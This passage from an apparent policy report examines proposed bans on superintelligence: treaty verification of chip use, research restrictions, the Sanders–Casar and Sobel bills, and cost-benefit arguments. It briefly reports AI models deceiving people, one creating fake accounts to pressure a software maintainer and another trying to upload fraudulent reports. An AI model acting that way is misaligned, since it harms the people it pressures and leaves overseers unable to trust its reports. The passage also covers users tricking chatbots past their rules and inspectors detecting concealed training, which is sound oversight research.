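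Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they say nobody can rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks.

### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The draft lets people keep running existing models, so inspectors must be able to distinguish this from training a new one. They would install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work that operators declared to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so this would prevent training while still letting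 existing models run. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Governments already inspect some private businesses constantly. American meat plants, for example, cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI survey, assumes that inspectors would face a foreign government spending billions to deceive them, which meat inspectors do not.

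Outside assessments are cautiously favourable. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. They thought rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. Scher co-wrote the report, so it is not fully independent of the treaty's designers.

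*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the American think tank RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews. It describes six ways to check compliance, each of which could eventually work on its own. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying.

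Governments could start using the human methods soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it supports the idea that countries could police large training runs but offers little evidence on whether they could enforce a limit of 16 chips.

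Research on the technical methods has moved from proposals to experiments. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a program that looks for secret training in data about a chip's activity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 to check what the chip is doing, and includes recordings in which it trained a model while supposedly only running one. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of testers publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo supplied the equipment for the H200 measurements, so it has a stake in the field.

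These experiments are very small compared with a treaty that would cover millions of chips. More than a thousand employees of AI companies said in an open letter of 28 July 2026 that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted by tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). Until better tools exist, a treaty would depend on inspectors inside data centres and on switching off whatever they could not check.

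### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If the trend continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, so anyone able to reach the treaty's limit could train it. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

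Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft agreement restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research, and punish those who carried it out. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

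The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the treaty to accept. Scher and colleagues themselves call them "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so a treaty that limited only one would let progress continue through the other. They hope the damage to other sciences will be negligible but concede that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI.

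The United States has done something similar with nuclear weapons. Under a 1946 law, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that might have decided it. A ban on publishing cheaper ways to train AI would hinder ordinary science more than this law does, because hospitals and universities could use those methods, while few people outside the military need to know how to build a bomb.

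Such a rule would be easier to enforce against researchers at the top AI companies than against small groups elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Intelligence agencies could keep track of that many people. But millions more have basic technical knowledge, and according to the draft's commentary, a few researchers with ordinary computers and a new approach would be much harder to notice.

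AI systems that do research create a newer problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they saw no clear sign that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so they concentrated on training. By late 2026, METR estimated that AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress considerably. If existing models can discover better algorithms, inspectors must also check how people use those models.

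*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that software could classify the work chips are doing and flag prohibited research. But users might disguise their requests, much as people already trick chatbots into ignoring their rules. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and running a model may stop being a reliable basis for rules, since models can increasingly improve their answers by doing more computation while they run. Scher and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and argued for stopping before such models existed, because controlling the use of models would require more invasive measures than controlling training. By that argument, it may already be too late for the draft treaty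 as written, which leaves existing models largely alone.

### Would states join, or cheat?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They propose starting with small steps, such as a joint declaration and shared information about AI hardware. In September 2026 the two countries' presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the channel was due to meet by November.

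Advocates believe governments would willingly join a ban if they understood the danger. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* points out that even North Korea, which broke international rules to build nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. On this view, racing to superintelligence is suicide, so no sane government would cheat. The page concedes that a government might still race if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

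That concession matters because Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. A leader who believed that figure might sincerely want a treaty that bound everyone, but would also see a 90% chance of survival, perhaps with enormous power for whoever built AGI first. That leader might be tempted to cheat, or might suspect a rival of cheating. Unless leaders thought extinction nearly certain, fear alone would not make countries comply, and the treaty would rely on inspections.

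Governments also have reason to distrust the inspectors. Data centres hold military secrets, personal records and valuable AI models, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their plan. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that an ideal scheme would prove that a country was following the rules while keeping its most important secrets safe. As a compromise, the draft would give sensitive sites more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. But a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at a military site, and the automated methods still need the most work.

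If a country broke the rules, others would begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, provided it was proportionate and stopped once the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues put this in writing because they think a clear threat is less likely to have to be carried out. The threat would probably deter a small country facing an alliance of great powers. It is less convincing against the United States or China, since an attack on either could start a nuclear war even if the treaty did not class it as aggression.

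A member could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

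A country might also ignore the treaty openly. Because the draft lets people keep their chips for permitted uses, a government with large data centres could immediately use them for prohibited training, leaving others little time to respond. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected that option because people would lose the use of today's AI and fewer governments would agree. They accept that the treaty might fail, and that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project continue and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

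## How close are governments to a ban?

Neither the American nor the British government supports a ban on superintelligence, but legislators in both countries proposed one in September 2026. Such a law has to define something that doesn't exist yet, and both bills would end up restricting AI well short of superintelligence.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released the full bill on 23 September.

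The bill would ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce the rules. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent. Congress could repeal it, but the sponsors' summary gives no condition for doing so. The 2025 Statement, by contrast, would lift its prohibition once there was scientific consensus and public support.

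The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). This threshold is ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the bill's threshold. The pause would start immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

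It therefore has no fixed length. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and a president who disliked the law could end it early by approving weak rules. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

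People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means a court dissolves them.

### What would count as superintelligence?

In an early summary of their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their definition also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

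The word "match" would have extended the ban on superintelligence to AGI, which is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. The phrase "a broad range" is even looser, since chatbots already do as well as most people at translation, summarising and much programming. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Astra did qualify, the summary's definition would have covered a product that was already on sale.

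The sponsors narrowed the definition before they introduced the bill. A system now has to *exceed* human cognitive ability, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Stan reports that it must do so in most domains or tasks. A system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

This is an improvement, but "most" is still much less than "nearly all". The answer also depends on which humans are the benchmark. A model might beat the average adult at most mental tasks and still lose to a specialist at each of them.

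### Would the bill ban AI that people already use?

Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November that it would. His argument rests on the bill's ban on precursors, not on its definition of superintelligence. The bill also bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even for use inside a company.

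The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call.

Schlangen's best evidence comes from the sponsors, who warned when they announced the bill that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' own account, leading companies already have AI that the bill would make illegal.

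In the incidents described earlier, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, and one of OpenAI's models tried to upload fraudulent reports. Both models would probably fail a test meant to rule out the ability to deceive humans. Because the bill forbids possession, it might also criminalize people who have downloaded a model to their own computers.

The charge is mostly right on the bill's wording. A court might read the list more narrowly and count a trait only if it is strong enough to lead to superintelligence, so minor deception by a chatbot would not matter. But companies could not rely on that reading when a mistake could mean prison.

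Schlangen's other complaints are weaker. He objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. Laws against owning explosives also apply before anyone is harmed, and a law meant to prevent extinction would have to. He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness is an ordinary standard in criminal law, though it is harsher when people can't tell which systems are illegal.

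The sponsors have not given a full answer. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause would not cover many useful systems, because they take fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, but the ban on precursor traits applies to any system that has one, regardless of how much computation its training took.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. It would drop most of the list. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The narrower bill would still need a test for when AI is automating research, the trait that best describes how AI companies already work.

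### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Miotti's group ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition does not compare AI with people, so it avoids the question of which humans to measure AI against. It also comes closer to what advocates fear, a system that nobody can stop.

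The definition has two odd results. A system that was good at hacking and little else might qualify if it could evade the police and do enough damage. A sufficiently powerful system would also qualify even if it was perfectly obedient or had been proven to be aligned, because the test concerns what the AI can do, not what it is likely to do.

As in America, the wider restrictions are on the way to superintelligence. The government would have to list four "precursor skills":

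- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful actions
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as weapons

A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. The draft makes it a crime to work on improving these skills but, unlike the American bill, does not forbid AI that already has them. If a company's work leads to a meaningful improvement, a court would presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have.

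This could stop a good deal of ordinary progress. A model that gets better at programming usually also gets better at finding security flaws in programs. ControlAI anticipated this and would require developers to identify and manage abilities that carry over. A security firm that trains AI to test its clients' defences would be deliberately improving the first skill. An investment firm with an automated trading system might be improving the third.

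The draft includes some safeguards against excessive restrictions. Before setting precautions, ministers would have to explain to Parliament which danger each one addresses and why together they restrict no more than necessary. They would have to review that explanation at least every six months. The burden on a developer would also have to be proportionate to the risk. These safeguards do not weaken the offence of deliberately improving a skill, and good intentions are no defence to it.

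Automating AI research is a separate offence. It applies when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each major stage. A company could let AI write code for its next model as long as somebody approved the plan before each stage. A company whose agents run long research projects by themselves would have to slow down or stop. This rule is more precise than the American one because it depends on how people use a system rather than what it can do.

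The maximum penalty for developing superintelligence or automating AI research would be life in prison. A court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine if it continued. For a company with £10 billion in annual sales, that would be up to £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each further day. The court would also order the models destroyed.

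This table applies the two texts to the same cases.

| Case | American bill | ControlAI's draft of the British bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI that equals people at nearly all mental tasks but does not surpass them | Outside the main definition, but illegal if it can automate AI research, as it almost certainly could | Illegal only if it could get past the authorities and seriously damage national security |
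| An existing model that can hack into computers | Illegal even to possess | Legal, unless it is dangerous enough to meet the main definition |
| A new model that hacks better because it programs better | Illegal | Training it is a crime if the company was reckless |
| A model that writes code for its successor while a person approves each stage | Illegal if it can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Legal under the rule on automated research |
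| A superintelligent system that scientists agree is safe | Illegal | Illegal if it could overpower the authorities, even if it never would |

The American bill would take away tools that people already have, while the British draft would mostly leave those tools alone and keep certain AI abilities near their present level. The draft would directly apply only in Britain, so a company could train the same model elsewhere. Sobel intends it as a first step towards international rules, and it would require the government to seek a global ban.

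### What happened in Parliament

Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbench MP argue briefly for a new law. Such bills very rarely pass, as Pinsent Masons note, because Parliament gives them little time and the government seldom supports them.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking for that support. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. Sobel also cites a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but its members support binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is less than a ban. Both groups are small compared with Parliament's 650 MPs and several hundred peers.

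The UK government refused to back Sobel's bill, saying it was not the right approach. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was open to narrower measures on national security.

The second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs debate a bill's principles for the first time, was due on 13 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs apparently never got to the bill. Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, called for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Such debates let backbenchers press ministers but do not change the law.

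The junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". But the government has struggled to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee has asked for a general AI law with a new system of oversight, which would be broader than Sobel's bill but much less drastic. *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026) reported the committee's demand in September.

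On 30 November Burnham proposed an international agreement instead. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham adopted the campaigners' idea of using the G20, but not their request for a ban.

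### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

At the UN General Assembly in September, Donald Trump again rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Sanders–Casar bill therefore has little chance while he is president and Republicans control Congress. Fortune reports that Congress has struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. One example is a 2025 bill that would require federal testing of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold ten times that of Sanders's pause. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refuse testing.

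Trump confusingly uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI. He prefers the word because, he said, "artificial" "makes it sound fake". On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so it would not widen the Sanders–Casar ban. But an American who hears that a senator wants to ban superintelligence may now reasonably think the ban would cover a phone's voice assistant.

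The same day, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors may find problems that a company has missed, but they could not order it to stop, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary promise.

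China has not endorsed a ban either. After Amodei warned in an essay that swarms of autonomous bots could take over the internet, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). The magazine also reports that President Xi Jinping said he believed AI will "always remain under human control". These brief public remarks don't show what China would accept in private talks.

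Other governments have gone a little further. That same week at the UN, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that AI must remain under human control, as Aguirre noted. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing".

Xi, Burnham and the 22 countries all endorse human control of AI in nearly the same words, but that doesn't mean they support a ban. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control superintelligence with present methods, a serious rule requiring control would forbid building it. A government that expects engineers to solve the problem can support the same rule and see no reason to stop. The wording is popular partly because it leaves open whether control requires a ban.

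### What AI companies want

Several AI company leaders, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, want more regulation than Trump does, according to Fortune. In September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

None of these measures would stop the companies' own work. Large companies can also afford tests and paperwork more easily than small rivals can, so their support for rules is weaker evidence of fear than asking to be stopped would be.

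Some of their employees have made that request. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. These employees know the technology and have something to lose by speaking out, but too few have signed to show what most of their colleagues think.

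Casar said that some people in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The usual worry is that rivals would carry on. To address this, the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the pause would begin before any such agreement existed. Brendan Steinhauser, an ally who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

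A court could also restrict the companies without a new law. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

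The leaders' warnings are awkward for the defence. But a judge would have to decide that building a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice, and laws against such practices usually deal with very different conduct, like false advertising and hidden fees. Even if the case succeeded completely, developers in China and American companies outside the case could continue.

### Does the public want a ban?

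Polls show that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but people can be uneasy without supporting a ban. The polling centre AP-NORC titled its October 2026 survey *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People who think so might want a ban on superintelligence, safety tests, protection for jobs, or simply fewer new products to learn.

The 2025 poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute is more relevant because it was specifically about superintelligence. The 64% who wanted nobody to build it until scientists agree that it is safe supported a conditional prohibition, which is not evidence of support for a permanent ban or for making it a crime to possess a chatbot that can deceive people. The wording probably raised the figure, since few people like to say that a company should build something before scientists think it is safe. The result could well be different if the question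 mentioned the medical advances people might give up or the chance that China would go ahead.

People also dislike AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Fortune cites a poll showing that Americans had become more worried about AI's effects on the environment over the past year. Anger about a data centre's use of water or electricity may help a politician who wants to restrict AI, but it isn't a basis for deciding which AI to restrict.

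The subject doesn't divide voters neatly by party. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. An alliance that broad might eventually pass a law, but its members fear different things and would first have to agree on what it should say.

### Too much or too little?

Governments seem more likely to restrict advanced AI too little than too much. The American government relies on voluntary audits, Britain is seeking principles before it passes a law, and neither bill is close to passing. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at even a few percent should find this inadequate, given what regulators demand of nuclear reactors, though someone who thinks the danger is negligible may consider it sufficient.

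A disaster could quickly bring governments closer to a ban. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever text is ready, and the American bill would outlaw AI that millions of people use. Bostrom has warned of a public backlash that goes too far, and a rushed vote on this bill is one way that could happen.

The result may be milder. The sponsors removed the word "match" within three weeks of announcing the bill, and by November Casar was talking about a much smaller one. A bill that needs votes from both parties would probably shrink further, because companies, hospitals and universities would ask for exemptions. Overreaction is therefore possible but less likely than doing too little, at least until something goes badly wrong.

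## When is a ban an overreaction?

A ban on superintelligence is an overreaction if its drawbacks outweigh the protection it gives, or if a milder measure would protect people nearly as well with far fewer drawbacks. Whether the objection is right therefore depends on the specific ban.

### Two ways to be wrong

Governments have to decide whether to ban superintelligence before anyone knows whether it would be safe. They may ban something that would have been safe, or permit something that turns out to be fatal.

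A mistaken ban deprives people of cures, inventions and income that AI would have brought them. Advocates would still rather risk banning too much, because a government can usually undo that mistake by lifting the ban, while extinction is permanent.

A mistaken ban is harder to notice, though. If governments ban superintelligence and nothing terrible happens, advocates will credit the ban, critics will say there was never any danger, and nobody will have built the system that could settle the argument. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) describes a bias that makes the mistake even harder to see. People dislike losses far more than they like equal gains, so they worry about what a new technology might take from them and overlook what it might have given them. If a patient dies of a disease that AI would have cured, few people will think to blame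 the ban.

### A simple rule

Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a ban, r the share of that risk that the ban removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C everything the ban costs. The ban is worth having if

p × r × L > C.

The left side is the loss that the ban prevents on average. Suppose that L includes only the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, and that the ban removes half the risk.

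| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Share removed (r) | Lives saved on average | The ban pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ½ | 400 million | $400 trillion, or more than three years of the world's output |
| 0.1% | ½ | 4 million | $4 trillion, or about two weeks of the world's output |

The dollar figures are based on a value of $1 million per life, far less than American regulators use. If a ban cost the world 1% of its output every year, its total cost would exceed the smaller sum within four years but would take centuries to exceed the larger one. So two people can accept the same rule and still disagree about a thirty-year ban, because one thinks catastrophe is a hundred times more likely than the other does.

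Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% might still accept a two-year pause if it removed half of that risk. It is doubtful that a pause would do so if developers then resumed with the same methods. A short pause does little harm but may also remove very little of the risk. A ban that made catastrophe more likely would not be worth having, even if it did no other harm.

### When the stakes are enormous

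Some people also count everyone who might live in the future if humanity survives. If that could be ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people, then even a ban that cut the chance of extinction from one in a million to one in two million would save five billion lives on average. Almost any ban against almost any imaginable danger would then pass the test, so the test would no longer help anyone choose.

Critics of a ban can use equally large numbers. If a ban might become permanent, and never building superintelligence would destroy most of humanity's potential, then C includes an enormous loss too. Call the chance of a permanent ban q and the loss it would cause M. The ordinary costs are tiny by comparison, so the rule becomes

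p × r × L > q × M.

If a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, M equals L, so the condition becomes p × r > q. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a ban that halves the risk is worth having only if it has less than a 5% chance of becoming permanent. At a 0.1% risk, that chance must be below one in 2,000. If a permanent ban would be only half as bad as extinction, both limits double.

Nobody can measure q any better than p, so the rule is little help in deciding whether a ban is an overreaction. But it implies that people who support a ban for the sake of future generations should care a great deal about how the ban would end.

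Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject basing a ban on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they point out that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

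They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then resolved the question. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because astronomers had seven years and could watch the asteroid without bringing it any closer, whereas AI developers learn about advanced systems largely by building them.

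Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is sensible advice when such policies are enough. But a government has to decide whether they are enough, even if it declines to estimate the risk.

### Better safe than sorry

Many advocates of a ban rely on some form of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists issued a stronger version, the Wingspread Declaration, which put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

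The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is closer to Wingspread, since it would prohibit development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Rio version would support a ban only if the ban was cost-effective, which the rule above is meant to determine.

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks as well as preventing them, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids regulating, doing nothing and anything in between. Genetically modified crops, for example, might harm the environment, but banning them might deprive hungry people of cheap food. For AI, the strong version would forbid building superintelligence, because it might kill everyone, and would also forbid a ban, because people might die of diseases that AI could have cured. Anyone who thinks the principle clearly favours one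 side is probably considering only some of the risks.

This objection refutes the slogan but not the case for a ban. The risks of banning and not banning may differ in size, and a government can compare them.

Sunstein himself later defended a narrower version. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even when it is unlikely. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can put a probability on the danger.

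Sunstein returned to the problem of unknown odds in *‘We simply do not know’*, with extinction from AI among his examples. One answer is the "maximin" rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an illustration he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B.

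The choice is easy because choosing B means giving up only $50. Gardiner, following the philosopher John Rawls, would apply maximin only if nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they give up. He adds that the threat must be realistic. Superintelligence arguably meets every condition except the one about gains. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He also warns that a society facing twenty uncertain catastrophes could spend everything it had on preventing one of them. He notes that earlier writers considered genetically modified crops and nuclear power good cases for maximin, and that these examples now look badly out of date.

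Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't sacrifice a great deal. A six-month pause comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a permanent ban doesn't, because it gives up all the gains and may itself be a catastrophe.

Yet he ends by supporting strong protective measures when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn more. He names AI as one such case and adds that "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". He does not say those measures should include a ban, but he evidently prefers some overreaction to too little protection.

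Opponents of AI regulation often cite Sunstein's earlier objection and leave this out. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article arguing that countries have a duty to regulate AI, makes this complaint, mainly against the legal scholar John McGinnis. He sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks because regulation would get in the way of AI's benefits. The article is right about Sunstein, but the duty it argues for is much weaker than a duty to prohibit AI.

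### Would something milder do?

A ban can do more good than harm and still be an overreaction if a milder policy would do better. For example, suppose AI threatens an average loss of 100 units. If a licensing system prevents 30 units of that loss but causes 5 of its own, the net gain is 25. If a ban prevents 50 but causes 30, the net gain is 20. The ban is better than nothing, but licensing is better still. If licensing prevented only 10, its net gain would be 5, and the ban would be the better choice.

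A measure is proportionate only if it is better than both doing nothing and the best alternative. Much of the argument over a ban is about how much of the danger milder measures would remove.

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has called this kind of alarm excessive since the 2023 open letter. He responded to the letter in *The Sky Is Not Falling*, saying that "fears about AI are out-of-control". In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), he wrote that proposals for a ban rest on "speculation, not evidence". He argued that today's AI systems are powerful tools and not autonomous threats, that they are already driving breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research, and that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind. Instead of a ban, he would monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems.

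Castro, who now runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made a similar argument against the Sanders–Casar bill in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026). He said that AI's benefits are "already tangible", while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He also warned that China would not stop just because America did.

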